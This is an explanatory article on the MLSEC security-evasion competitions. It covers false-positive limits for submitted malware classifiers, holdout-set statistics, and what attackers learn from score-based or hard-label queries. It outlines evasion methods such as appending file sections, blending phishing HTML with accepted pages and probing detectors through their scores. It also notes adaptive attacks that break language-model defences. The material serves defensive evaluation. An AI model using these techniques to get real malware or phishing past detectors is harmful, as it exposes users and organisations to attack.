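# Competitions that test security classifiers against evasion: accuracy limits for defenders, query access for attackers, and sandbox checks

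## What are these competitions, and why are they held?

A security classifier is a program that labels an input, such as a file, a web page or a message to a chatbot, as malicious or benign. Antivirus software and phishing filters both contain classifiers. Many of them learn from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules, and attackers have reason to look for inputs that they mislabel. An evasion competition recreates this conflict under set rules. The organiser or one group of participants supplies the classifiers. Other participants alter malicious inputs until the classifiers label them benign, and the organiser checks that the altered inputs are still harmful.

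The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) ran every year from 2019 to 2022, and Windows malware was the main event in three of those years. Later contests applied the format to Android apps and to the classifiers that guard language models.

### From a file to a verdict

*Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020) describes a pipeline that most malware classifiers share. The software first converts the file into a list of numbers, called features. A trained model then combines the features into a single score, which can be read as the probability that the file is malware. The classifier labels the file "malicious" if the score reaches a fixed threshold and "benign" if it doesn't. In symbols, a file z counts as malware when f(φ(z)) ≥ θ, where φ is the conversion, f is the model and θ is the threshold.

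EMBER, a public dataset from 2018 that covers about 1.1 million files, provides examples of these features. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) lists several, including the file's size, how many functions it imports and exports, whether it has a digital signature, and how many web addresses and file paths appear in its text. The second version of the EMBER format represents each file as 2,381 numbers. The third version, which Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) introduced in *EMBER2024* along with a newer dataset, uses 2,568.

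Suppose a classifier uses only four features. A 90-kilobyte file with no signature, four imported functions and three web addresses becomes (90, 0, 4, 3), and the model computes a score of 0.84 from these numbers. Whether the classifier flags the file as malware depends on the threshold. Suppose five malicious files score 0.97, 0.91, 0.84, 0.62 and 0.35, and five benign files score 0.70, 0.41, 0.22, 0.10 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.8, the classifier catches three of the malicious files and raises no false alarms. At 0.5 it catches four and wrongly flags one benign file. At 0.3 it catches all five and wrongly flags two. The share of malicious inputs that a classifier catches is its true positive rate (TPR), or detection rate, and the share of benign inputs that it wrongly flags is its false positive rate (FPR). Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 raised the TPR from 60% to 100% and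 the FPR from 0% to 40%. Changing the threshold cannot improve both rates at once; that requires a better model.

Real classifiers do far better than this toy one, but they face the same trade-off. The baseline model of Joyce and colleagues catches 94.48% of malware at an FPR of 1%. At that rate, scanning a disk with 200,000 harmless files produces 2,000 false alarms. They note that many detection tasks need an FPR below 0.1%.

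The organisers of the first MLSEC adjusted their models' thresholds so that every malware sample would start out detected. According to Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, the post that introduced the contest, one of the three models then had an FPR below 0.5%, but the other two flagged more than half of all benign files, which made them impossible to deploy. To evade either of those two, an altered sample had to score lower than the typical benign file. Later editions only admitted defences whose FPR was within set limits.

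Evasion means changing a malicious input so that the classifier labels it benign while it keeps its harmful function. In the toy example, with the threshold at 0.8, an attacker whose file scores 0.84 needs to lower the score by a little over 0.04 without breaking the file. How hard this is depends a good deal on what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker has the model itself and can compute the score of any draft on their own computer. If the model is a neural network, the attacker can also compute its gradient, which shows how the score would respond to a small change in each input value. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. The output may include the score or only the verdict; the second case is called hard-label access. Under hard-label access, an attacker who lowers the file's score from 0.84 to 0.81 still sees only "malicious"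 and can't tell that the change helped.

### Why a program is harder to alter than a picture

Windows stores programs in the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file begins with headers, which hold the information Windows needs to load the program, such as the processor type and the size and location of the program's parts. A section table follows, with one entry for each section. Sections are blocks of bytes that hold the program's own code, data, constants and so on. An import table lists the functions that the program uses from Windows or other software, such as those for opening a file or contacting a server. The file may also have extra bytes after the last section, called appended data or the overlay. Windows does not load these bytes when it starts the program, so their content does not affect what the program does unless the program reads them itself, as some installers do.

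Static analysis examines these parts without running the program. Dynamic analysis runs it, normally in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what the program does. A static classifier is fast and can classify a program before it does any damage, but it relies on what the file looks like, not on what the program does when run. MLSEC used both kinds of analysis. Static classifiers were the target in 2019, and a sandbox was used to check that altered files still behaved as they had before.

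A referee is necessary because small changes can break a program, while they rarely matter in an image. Most early research on fooling machine learning used images. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after one pixel changes colour slightly, so the attacker need not check. Elastic notes that in a program, a single changed byte can corrupt the format or destroy the function. Demetrio and colleagues give two examples, both in the oldest part of the header: a two-byte signature at the start of the file, and a four-byte number that points to the main header. If an attacker alters either, Windows treats the program as corrupt and will not run it. Changing a byte in the middle of the code may be just as damaging, since it may be part of an instruction.

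Demetrio and colleagues explain that attackers therefore have two options. They can make deep changes and run every version to check that it still works, which takes a lot of computing time. Or they can change only parts that don't affect the program's behaviour, which is quick but leaves them less to change.

The same difficulty separates feature-space attacks from problem-space attacks. A feature-space attack changes only the model's input numbers. For example, it can set "imported functions" from four to zero to lower the score. But a program that has lost the function it uses to open files can no longer open them, and there may be no working program with the desired list of numbers. A problem-space attack changes the real file, so its changes can break the program. MLSEC accepted only real files.

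Researchers had given this less attention than one might expect. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, went through the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% ran their experiments on image data, and only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion. (Hyrum Anderson, the second author, is also a founder of MLSEC. Much of what exists in writing about the series comes from people who ran it or entered it.)

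### What a contest adds to a laboratory study

In an ordinary study of a defence, the people who designed it also attack it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) set out the standard that every proposed defence should come with an adaptive attack, meaning one built after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, observes that many academic evaluations still use attacks that are not adapted to the defence being tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences for language models and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

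Such gaps can arise without bad faith. Authors have less to publish if they break their own defence, and they can only try the attacks they think of. In a contest, other people attack the defence. They get a prize for succeeding and work in ways the defender did not plan for. The Technical University of Braunschweig team that won the 2020 defence track stresses in *Against All Odds* (2020) that its system had resisted attacks from people with no connection to it.

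These competitions provide some evidence of how well a defence works, though less than it may seem. A successful evasion proves that the defence can be beaten, because the organiser has the file and can run it again. But a defence that survives has been tested only against the people who entered, for as long as they kept trying. The prizes at MLSEC were modest (a graphics card in 2019 and $2,500 in cloud credits for each winner in 2020), and a criminal group with money at stake might work longer.

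The organisers had aims besides measurement. Endgame, the security company that supplied the models in 2019 and is now part of Elastic, sold an antivirus engine based on machine learning. Elastic presents the contest as an expression of the company's view that secrecy is no protection. In the announcement, GlobeNewswire's *Endgame, MRG Effitas and VMRay Partner on Machine Learning Static Evasion Contest* (2019), Zoltan Balazs, the other founder, argued that the contest was needed because researchers knew a lot about evading detectors that match known signatures but had published very little about evading learned models. Microsoft (2020), which sponsored the second edition, hoped to introduce people who attack image classifiers to the problems of computer security, and security staff to machine learning. Winners had to publish their methods. A year later Microsoft called the contest educational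 and cited its own survey, in which 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems.

These aims sometimes conflict. A contest that teaches beginners should be easy to enter, while one that measures robustness needs the strongest attackers it can find. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) explains that the organisers added the phishing track because HTML (the code of a web page) is easier to modify than a compiled program, so more people could take part.

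### MLSEC from 2019 to 2022

The idea dates from October 2018, when Anderson, then at Endgame, proposed a contest to Balazs, then at the antivirus testing company MRG Effitas, who had just given a talk. According to MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*, which Balazs wrote, Endgame provided the models, Balazs built the website, and a third company, VMRay, contributed the sandbox. They launched the contest in August 2019 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas.

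SECRET (2020), a blog by a research team at the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil that came second, summarises that year's rules. Each contestant received 50 working malware files and three classifiers, each of which detected all 50. The classifiers were white-box, and contestants could query them on their own machines as often as they liked. An altered file had to produce the same indicators of compromise (IoCs) in the sandbox as the original. IoCs are traces of malicious behaviour, such as files the program writes or servers it contacts. A file earned one point for each classifier it evaded, for a maximum of 150 points across all files, and the first contestant to reach the highest total won.

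Two of the three classifiers, MalConv and a variant of it, were neural networks that read the raw bytes of a file. The variant can count only evidence that a file is malicious. The third classifier used EMBER features. William Fleshman reached 150 points on 28 August, less than three weeks after the launch, and another contestant did so within hours.

| Year | Organisers and partners | Tracks | Attackers' access | Participation |
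| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Endgame, MRG Effitas, VMRay | Malware, attack only (50 files, 3 models) | White-box | About 70 registered; 11 evaded at least one model |
| 2020 | Microsoft, CUJO AI, MRG Effitas, VMRay | Malware defence, then malware attack (50 files, 3 models) | Black-box, hard-label; one of the models was public | About 60 registered; 2 valid defences; 5 evaded at least one model |
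| 2021 | Microsoft, CUJO AI, NVIDIA, MRG Effitas, VMRay | Malware defence, then malware attack; phishing attack | Black-box; phishing models returned scores | More than 120 registered; 6 submitted defences qualified |
| 2022 | CUJO AI, Robust Intelligence, Adversa AI | Phishing attack; face recognition attack | Black-box, no limit on queries | 78,214 requests to the phishing track and 891,640 to the face track |

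The figure of 11 successful contestants in 2019 comes from MRG Effitas. It is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that dozens of researchers besides the top scorers had achieved high scores. The lower count is probably more accurate, because Balazs ran the platform.

By 2020 the founders had moved, Anderson to Microsoft and Balazs to the network security company CUJO AI, and the contest moved with them. It now had two phases. From 15 June to 23 July participants could submit a classifier, and from 6 August to 18 September anyone could attack the classifiers that had met the accuracy and speed limits. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) reports only two valid submissions. Balazs had hoped for more, but remarked that the contest was asking people to hand over a working product of a kind that companies sell. The organisers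 added the EMBER model as a third. The attack phase was only loosely "black-box", because everyone had a copy of EMBER and each defending team knew its own entry. A team that both defended and attacked therefore faced only one model whose internals it did not know.

The third edition had the most malware defences, with six submitted classifiers qualifying, and registrations doubled. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that half of the surveyed participants came from information security, 38% from machine learning and 12% from general software engineering. So the professions did mix as Microsoft had wanted, at least among those who answered. In the new phishing track, contestants had to alter the HTML of ten phishing pages so that each page looked the same in a browser but got past seven detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues, who obtained the organisers' data,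 describe these detectors as closed systems that returned a probability of phishing, which gives an attacker much more information than a verdict alone.

The 2022 competition dropped the malware tracks and, with them, the defence phase. CUJO AI's *Call for Contestants to Compete in the Annual Machine Learning Security Evasion* (2022) names the organisers as Balazs, Anderson (by then at Robust Intelligence) and Eugene Neelou of Adversa AI. Both companies work on the security of AI systems. Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* (2022) also lists Microsoft as a partner. The phishing track returned in a harder form. In the face recognition track, contestants altered photographs of ten celebrities so that a model would recognise each celebrity as each of the other nine, which required 90 images. This differs from malware evasion because a photograph has no harmful function that the attacker must preserve.

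In *MLSEC 2022* (2022), the closing post of that edition, CUJO AI reassured readers that the malware tracks might return and mentioned improvements for the following year's face recognition challenge. There appears to have been no fifth edition. There also seems to be no public notice that the series has ended, so the reason it stopped is unknown.

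## What must a defence achieve before it may be attacked?

No attacker can evade a classifier that labels every file as malicious, but such a classifier would also block all legitimate software. It would still have won the defence track of MLSEC, where first place went to the classifier with the fewest evasions. A contest that ranks defences by how rarely attackers evade them must therefore set accuracy and speed limits that a defence has to meet before it enters the attack phase.

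The first MLSEC had no such test, and according to Elastic, two of the competition's three models flagged more than half of all benign files. In *Shallow Security*, Ceschin ran all three models on the files of a fresh Windows installation. MalConv flagged 71.21% of the programs and 56.40% of the DLLs (libraries of code that programs share). The MalConv variant flagged 87.72% and 80.55%, respectively, and the EMBER model flagged none.

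The Federal University of Paraná team, which includes Ceschin, entered a classifier called needforspeed in the 2020 defence track. In *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware*, Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2020) describe retraining it with 594 evasive files from the 2019 contest. The retrained version caught every malicious file they tried, including their own 2020 attack files, none of which the original had detected, so it would look perfect if judged by evasions alone. But it also flagged 78.54% of the programs in a fresh Windows installation, compared with 0.1% for the original.

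### The limits of 2020 and 2021

Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020) said only that defences would have to detect real malware at "moderate false-positive rates". According to the Paraná team's blog, SECRET (2020), the rules required a false-positive rate of at most 1%, a true-positive rate of at least 90%, and a verdict on any file within five seconds. Participants submitted their classifier as a Docker image, which packages a program with all the software it needs, so that the organisers could run it on their own machines. The organisers measured both rates on a holdout set of labelled files that they kept from participants. The 2021 rules, quoted in SECRET (2021), kept both accuracy limits and added that Microsoft and the other contest parties would choose the test files.

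The TPR limit helped the organisers find enough malware for the attack phase, although a classifier that misses a lot of malware would lose even without the limit. CUJO AI explains that the organisers used only samples that all the models initially detected. If three models each miss 10% of malware, and their misses are unrelated, all three detect about 73% of samples. With six models, the share falls to 53%. Weaker defences would have left the organisers with fewer samples, and those would have been unusually easy to detect.

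Keeping the test files secret stops participants from fitting their classifiers to them. A participant who had the files could write a program that recognises each benign file by its fingerprint and flags everything else. The program would pass with a false positive rate of zero and then be almost impossible to evade.

The time limit had the largest effect on what kind of defence people could build. Ceschin and colleagues advise against dynamic analysis where a decision must be fast, because it needs a sandbox. With five seconds per file, defenders had good reason to rely on static analysis. Even static analysis could be too slow. The first version of needforspeed took more than five seconds on some files because its library for reading PE files was slow. Switching to another library cut the time for those files to about two seconds, but the new library represented some header fields differently,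 so the team had to adjust the model.

SECRET objected that the limit also protected droppers. A dropper carries another program inside it, writes that program to disk and starts it. The team argued that to detect a dropper reliably, a classifier has to extract the hidden program and examine it separately, which takes longer than five seconds. The post proposes separate classes for fast and thorough classifiers, with different time limits. This would have been fairer to slow defences, but there were only two valid entries in 2020. A short limit also makes sense because antivirus software that checks a program before it starts can't keep the user waiting for long, and because the organisers had to pay for the computing. CUJO AI counted almost 90,000 malware submissions in 2021. At five seconds each, a single model would need about 125 hours to process them.

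Submitting a defence as a Docker image also prevents its owner from retraining the model after seeing the first attacks. The program may still behave differently under load than it did in the test. SECRET's 2021 classifier, which had to fit into 1.5 GB of memory, ran without trouble when the team uploaded it. It then froze during the attack phase because the team had set no limit on the size of the model's decision trees. While it was frozen, the contest counted as an evasion every working malware file that anyone submitted.

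That default was also a design choice. Treating a missing response as "benign" punishes unstable software, while treating it as "malicious" gives defenders a reason to crash on difficult files. Needforspeed did something similar within the rules by labelling as malware any file it could not parse. This is sensible against attackers who damage a file's headers, but it also flags unusual benign files that fail to parse.

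Two defences met these limits in 2020 and six in 2021, but nobody outside the contest can say how many failed. Ceschin and colleagues remark that they never learned how many teams had tried.

### How much does a 1% limit prove?

The organiser measures FPR on a sample of benign files, so the measured rate can differ from the true rate by chance. A classifier with a true FPR of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of flagging none of n benign files. For p = 1%, this chance first drops below 5% at n = 299. An organiser therefore needs about 300 benign files and no false positives to claim with 95% confidence that a classifier's FPR is under 1%. With one false positive, the requirement rises to 473 files.

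MLSEC had a looser standard. It required only the measured false positive rate to be within 1%, so a classifier with a higher true rate could pass by chance. With 5,000 benign files, a classifier may make up to 50 errors and still pass. If its true rate is 1.2%, it will make 60 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.7, and will pass about one time in nine. To support "under 1%" with 95% confidence, the organiser would have to allow only about 38 errors.

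The organisers do not appear to have published the size of their holdout set. The table gives a classifier's chance of passing a 1% limit at three possible holdout sizes.

| True FPR | 500 benign files | 5,000 benign files | 50,000 benign files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8% | 79% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9% | 70% | 80% | 99% |
| 1.2% | 44% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 1.5% | 24% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

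A test with 500 files is still enough for the main purpose, which is to reject classifiers as poor as one that flags half of all benign files. It distinguishes poorly between true FPRs of 0.9% and 1.2%, and would reject three in ten classifiers with a true FPR of 0.9%, even though they meet the limit.

Even a classifier that truly meets the limit may be of little use, because malicious files are rare in most places. Suppose a company scans 100,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. At a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, the classifier catches 90 malicious files and flags 999 benign ones, so only about 8% of its 1,089 alarms are real. If half the files were malicious, as they might be in a test set, about 99% of the same classifier's alarms would be real. *Enabling Fair ML Evaluations* (Pendlebury, 2018) calls neglecting this effect the base-rate fallacy, and warns that even an FPR of 0.1% can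 mean millions of false alarms alongside a few thousand correct ones.

In the company example, an FPR of 0.1% would make 47% of the alarms real, and it would take 0.01% to reach 90%. Vendors have commercial reasons to care. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) notes that a false alarm interferes directly with a client's normal work and usually requires a prompt investigation. Parikh (2018), in *Protecting the Protector*, a talk on machine learning in Microsoft's Windows Defender, gives the example of a model with an FPR of 0.0001% when it acts only on files that it considers more than 90% likely to be malware. That is one benign file in a million, and 10,000 times stricter than the MLSEC limit. (It was one component among several, so it could afford to miss malware that the others would catch.)

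MLSEC could hardly have checked a limit that strict. Even if a defence makes no errors, an organiser needs 2,995 benign files to support a false-positive rate "under 0.1%", about 30,000 for 0.01%, and about three million for the rate in Parikh's example. A stricter limit would also have forced defenders to raise their thresholds and miss more malware, and the competition already had few entries. One per cent is a reasonable limit for keeping out absurd defences, but meeting it does not show that a defence is ready for use.

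### The needforspeed threshold

The Paraná team's classifier, Needforspeed, is a random forest, a group of 100 decision trees whose combined output is the probability that a file is benign. By default, such a model labels a file benign if that probability is above 50%. To meet the contest's limit, the team raised the threshold to 80%. SECRET reports that this cut the FPR from 8.5%, far too high for the contest, to below 0.1%. The result is puzzling, because requiring a higher probability before labelling a file benign should raise the FPR.

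The code published in the same post cannot lower the FPR as usually defined, given the same model and files. It labels a file as malware whenever the probability of its being benign is below 80%, so it flags everything the default rule flags, plus every file between 50% and 80%. Take four benign files with probabilities of 95%, 85%, 70% and 40%. The default rule flags only the file at 40%, an FPR of 25%. The team's rule also flags the file at 70%, which raises the FPR to 50%. To lower the FPR, the team would have had to require strong evidence that a file was *malicious*, as in Parikh's example.

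The later paper by Ceschin and colleagues does not resolve this, because it describes the same rule and repeats the same two figures. In their slides, *All You Need to Know to Win a Cybersecurity Adversarial Machine Learning*, Ceschin and Botacin (2021) write that the threshold is meant to make the classifier "more aggressive", which fits the code, and on the same slide they report the fall from 8.5% to 0.1%. SECRET, writing about the 2021 model, says that a bigger threshold makes it treat more files as malware. So the team knew which way the threshold worked, and the problem is in the figures.

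One possible explanation is that the 8.5% is a false negative rate, the share of malware labelled benign, which the 80% rule would reduce. The blog post gives this some support. It says the 8.5% came from a test on the previous year's samples, and the 2019 samples that the organisers had released were all malware, whereas calculating an FPR requires benign files. However, the slides attribute both figures to the EMBER test set, which also contains benign files. The paper also reports an FPR of 0.1% on the programs of a fresh Windows installation, where the term clearly refers to benign programs that the model flagged. Perhaps the two figures come from different files, or measure different things. Since the classifier was admitted, its FPR on the organisers' files must have been within the limit, whatever effect the threshold had.

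The same blog post also complains that the models in the contest were so biased towards detecting malware that they mislabelled most benign files from the Windows system folder, and would be impractical in real use. But all three models had met the 1% FPR limit, the team's own paper reports an FPR of 0.1% for needforspeed on Windows programs, and the EMBER model had flagged no Windows files in Ceschin's test of the 2019 version. SECRET doesn't say which models it tested or on how many files. If the complaint is accurate, the organisers' holdout set must have contained very few Windows system files.

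### Which benign files?

The 2021 contest provides better evidence that a defence could pass the test without being accurate in general, and it comes from the winners. SECRET set out to build a model that flagged as much as possible and still got in. An early version, trained on EMBER data alone, caught 27.48% of the evasive files from previous contests and raised no false alarms on a fresh Windows installation. The team then added the 50 evasive files from 2020 to the training data and set the threshold at 75%. The result missed only 0.31% of the evasive files, and its FPR on the Windows files was 2.57%. (The test set included the 50 files that the team had just used for training, so the miss rate is a little flattering.)

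The model passed, although its FPR of 2.57% is well over the limit. A classifier with that true rate would pass by luck about 27% of the time on 100 benign files, but less than 0.1% of the time on 1,000. So unless the team was very lucky, the organisers' set was either small or easier than the team's own. SECRET describes the organisers' set as very limited and unlike what is on a real user's machine.

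When the team tested the model on benign software from several other sources, it labelled almost everything as malware. The team's 2020 model and the EMBER model made the same mistake much less often. The aggressive model won the defence track with 162 evasions, against 193 for the runner-up, and the team concluded that "sometimes overfitting is rewarded". The team had broken no rule, but the result does not show how much of the 31-evasion lead came from a more robust model and how much from a tendency to flag benign files that the organisers did not test.

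Whether a classifier meets a limit on its FPR depends on the files in the holdout set, because the FPR on a mixed set is a weighted average of the rates on its parts. Suppose a classifier flags 0.5% of Windows system files and 60% of software from small publishers. If small-publisher software makes up 5% of the set and Windows system files make up the rest, the FPR is 3.5%, and the classifier fails a 1% limit. The same classifier passes if the small-publisher share is below about 0.8%. A fresh Windows installation is the easiest source of files that are certain to be benign, but an organiser who fills the holdout set from one is in effect limiting false positives only on Windows files.

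The runner-up's design raises the same issue. *amsqr at MLSEC-2021* (Mosquera, 2021) describes a defence that puts each file through six layers of checks, any of which can raise the alarm, so false alarms add up. If each layer wrongly flags 0.2% of benign files, and no two flag the same ones, the whole defence flags 1.2% and fails the test, although each layer would pass easily on its own. One layer looks for anomalies such as compression and extra bytes after the last section. Many harmless installers have one or both. Whether a defender can treat these features as suspicious and still pass depends on how many installers the organiser has put in the holdout set.

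Malware samples raise a similar problem for the TPR limit. The Paraná team first planned to enter a model trained on Brazilian malware. Its research version had scored almost 98% on a combined measure of accuracy in Brazil, but the model did surprisingly badly on samples from the 2019 contest. When Ceschin and colleagues compared it with a version trained on EMBER, each did better on malware from its own region. A limit of 90% would have excluded the model trained on Brazilian malware from MLSEC and might have excluded the EMBER version from a Brazilian contest.

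An organiser could reduce the problem by applying the limit separately to each kind of benign file, such as system files, installers, games, tools from small publishers and programs that people wrote for their own use. A classifier could then no longer make up for a bad result on one kind with good results on the others. With five kinds, and the standard of 95% confidence with no errors, the organiser would need about 1,500 benign files instead of 300. The organiser would also have to be sure that each file is benign, which is harder for an obscure tool than for a part of Windows.

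### One test, repeated tests or a penalty

A pass-or-fail limit is easy to understand, participants know it in advance, and the organiser can rank passing defences on evasions alone. The 2025 Android contest also set its limit at 1%. However, a defence with an FPR of 0.1% gets no credit over one at 0.9%, although it would raise a ninth as many false alarms, and the one at 0.9% will usually be harder to evade. Defenders therefore have a reason to stay only just under the limit. On a holdout set of 5,000 benign files, a defender who wants a 95% chance of passing would aim for a true FPR of about 0.8%.

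Testing only once also misses any later change. This matters most for a stateful defence, which stores earlier queries and flags new ones that resemble them. The store is empty when the organiser admits the defence. By the middle of the attack phase, it may hold thousands of altered files, some built by attackers to look like ordinary software, and the defence may start to flag ordinary software too. After the 2020 contest, SECRET asked the organisers to evaluate false positives at every step, but its account of 2021 mentions only a check at submission. A recheck during the attack phase could also have caught the team's frozen classifier, if it came at the right time.

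When a defence is checked repeatedly, pooling the results works much better than requiring it to pass every round. With three rounds of 5,000 new benign files each, and a rule that a defence must pass all three, a classifier with a true FPR of 1.2% would almost never pass, but one with 0.9%, which is within the limit, would be eliminated about half the time. On the combined 15,000 files, the classifier at 1.2% passes about 1% of the time and the one at 0.9% about 91% of the time. If the organiser reuses the same files, a classifier with no memory and no random component will give the same answers every time, so the recheck can reveal only faults and the effects of memory.

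Adding a false-positive penalty to the score would give defenders a reason to reduce their FPR below the limit. Let a defence's score be E + cF, where E is the number of evasions, F is the FPR in percentage points, c is the penalty per point, and the lowest score wins. Suppose one defence has 160 evasions and an FPR of 0.9%, while another has 200 evasions and an FPR of 0.1%. Under a pass-or-fail limit of 1%, the defence with 160 evasions wins. With c = 20 it still wins, by 178 to 202, but with c = 100 it loses, by 250 to 210. The two tie at c = 50. Choosing c means judging how many evasions a false alarm is worth, and a hospital and a bank might well disagree about that. The penalty also depends on the holdout set, because flagging kinds of benign file that are missing from the set does not raise the measured FPR. An organiser would still want an upper limit on the FPR, because a classifier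 that flags everything could win if the penalty were very low. Where defenders run a live service, as in AI Village's *AI Cyber League*, a contest could penalise false alarms as they occur.

After the 2021 contest, SECRET suggested also letting participants submit benign files and score when a classifier labelled them as malware. Contestants would then have a reason to seek out the software that the organiser had left out, and a model that flagged almost everything outside a fresh Windows installation would have lost points within hours. This kind of attack would be harder to referee. The organiser can compare altered malware with the original file, but has no original for a contestant's benign file, so someone has to establish that it does no harm. The organiser would also have to decide whether it counts as a false alarm when a classifier flags a harmless program that its author has packed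 and disguised to look like malware, and that no ordinary user would install.

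## What should attackers be able to learn by querying a defence?

Once a defence has passed the admission test, the organiser must decide how much of it attackers may see. In 2019 contestants had the complete models on their own computers, so nobody could have counted their queries. An organiser who keeps the models on a server can return a score for each input, as in the phishing tracks of MLSEC. splint's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition*, an entrant's account of a phishing track with eight models (probably the 2022 one, since 2021 had seven), describes an interface that returned scores from all eight. The organiser can instead return only a verdict, as in the malware tracks of 2020 and 2021. Kaspersky, a security company whose staff entered both attack tracks in 2021, reports that the malware interface returned 0 for a clean file and 1 for a malicious one. The organiser can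 also withhold all feedback until the contest is over.

A contest that gives attackers no feedback may make defences look much stronger than they are, as the experience of Kaspersky's malware team suggests. The team trained a neural network on EMBER data, assuming that the defenders had done the same, and used its gradient to choose changes that lowered the score. The altered files also got much lower scores from models of quite different designs that the team had trained on the same data. But five of the six contest models still detected them, and the sixth was a weak model that almost any change could defeat. Without feedback, the team would have entered those files. By querying the contest models, it found a different method and reached about 180 of the 300 available points before the sandbox check, which dropped the team to sixth place.

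### Searching with a score and without one

Suppose a file scores 0.85, the threshold is 0.8, and the attacker knows ten changes that leave the program working. Three of them lower the score by 0.02 each and the other seven raise it by the same amount, but the attacker doesn't know which are which. The file evades the classifier only if the attacker makes all three helpful changes and none of the others, which brings the score to 0.79.

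An attacker who sees scores submits the original, then ten versions with one change each, and notes which three scored lower. A twelfth query combines those three changes and confirms the evasion. Under hard-label access, where the attacker sees only the classifier's verdict, the first eleven queries all return "malicious", and so does every other combination except the right one. There are 1,023 combinations, so an attacker who tries them in random order needs 512 queries on average.

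The example exaggerates the gap, because a sensible attacker would not search at random. Hard-label attacks often start with an input that the classifier already accepts. The attacker mixes in more and more of the malicious input until the verdict changes, which locates the boundary between the two labels. From a point on the boundary, the attacker makes n small random changes r₁ to rₙ and records a value zᵢ for each, which is +1 if the classifier accepts the result and −1 if it doesn't. The average of the products zᵢrᵢ points roughly away from the malicious side. The attacker moves in that direction and repeats the process. Each query returns a yes or no instead of a numerical score, so a reliable average takes many queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) reports that the first attack of this kind needed over 100,000 queries to find small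 changes reliably on large image datasets. Later attacks cut that by a factor of ten to a thousand.

Researchers developed these methods for images, where any blend of two pictures is another picture. They are harder to use on programs, because blending two programs usually doesn't produce a valid one. Web pages are easier to blend, and Ryan Reeves, who came third in the 2021 phishing track, did something similar by hand. According to CUJO AI, he went down a list of popular websites until he found one that all seven models accepted, Adobe's home page, and then combined it step by step with the phishing page.

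Kaspersky's team, which won the phishing track, got some of its most useful information from scores that were still too high to pass. To test whether its decoding script was triggering detection, the team submitted an otherwise empty page that contained the script. The first four models scored the page at about 0.074 and the other three at about 0.19. A page had to score below 0.1 to pass, so if the models had returned only labels, the team would have seen three verdicts of "phishing" and might well have blamed the script. The scores were low enough for the team to rule out the script, and it changed the text around the hidden page instead.

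Attackers can learn about a defence even when it returns only hard labels. Kaspersky's malware team added sections from a malicious file to the end of a clean one, and one of the models labelled the result clean. When the team put the same sections before the clean ones, the model labelled the file malicious. The team concluded that this model ignored a file's last sections. An attacker facing several models can also use the number evaded as a crude score. With six models, for example, the attacker can see whether a change raises that number from two to three.

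In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) doubt that any security-critical system would return confidence scores. The commercial detector of sexual images that they attacked did grade each picture from 1 to 5, but it was a service that customers pay to query. If security-critical systems do withhold scores, then returning hard labels without scores is the more realistic choice for a contest. Scores are still defensible in a track for newcomers, who would learn little from repeatedly getting the same label, such as "phishing".

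### What the query rules changed

Microsoft announced that the number of queries would affect the final ranking in the 2020 contest, and in practice it broke ties. Balazs, writing for CUJO AI, noticed that people submitted files much more slowly and seemed cautious. The engines made 5,654 checks in the whole contest. Reeves briefly overtook the Paraná team on the tie-break in the last hours by using fewer queries, until the organisers found that a bug had let broken files count. *Against All Odds*, by the Braunschweig team, puts the leading attacker's total at 741 queries.

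Mosquera, the runner-up in 2021, reports that contestants that year could query the malware models without limit but had to wait an hour between sandbox submissions. The third-placed attacker used 55,701 queries, almost ten times as many as all the 2020 contestants combined. Unlimited access probably contributed, but the 2021 contest also had six models instead of three and twice as many registrations.

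| Track and place | Queries | Evasions | Queries per evasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malware 2020, first | 741 | 150 | 4.9 |
| Malware 2021, first | 600 | 196 | 3.1 |
| Malware 2021, second | 3,004 | 167 | 18.0 |
| Malware 2021, third | 55,701 | 115 | 484 |
| Phishing 2021, first | 320 | 70 | 4.6 |
| Phishing 2021, fourth | 9,982 | 70 | 143 |
| Phishing 2021, ninth | 110,222 | 3 | 36,741 |

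More queries did not lead to more evasions. The phishing contestant who made 110,222 queries came last. The organisers, who knew something about the models' internals, had needed about 5,000 queries to reach full marks in their own tests.

One team's low call count could also affect how rivals attacked. When Kaspersky's phishing team joined, the leader already had full marks with 343 calls. The team had considered sending the models many pages, training copies on the answers and attacking the copies offline. It gave up that plan because collecting the answers alone would have taken too many calls to win the tie-break. The team says the tight budget probably made the contest more realistic.

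### One query or six?

CUJO AI announced that the 2021 malware winner had needed "only 1 query per two model evasions", and reported 600 queries over six models and 196 evasions. Those figures give about three queries per evasion, six times the announced rate. The two statements agree only if "query" means something different in each. If the 600 counts verdicts from individual models, and each file went to all six, the winner submitted 100 files. That gives 1.96 evasions per file, which matches the announced rate if sending a file to all six models counts as one query.

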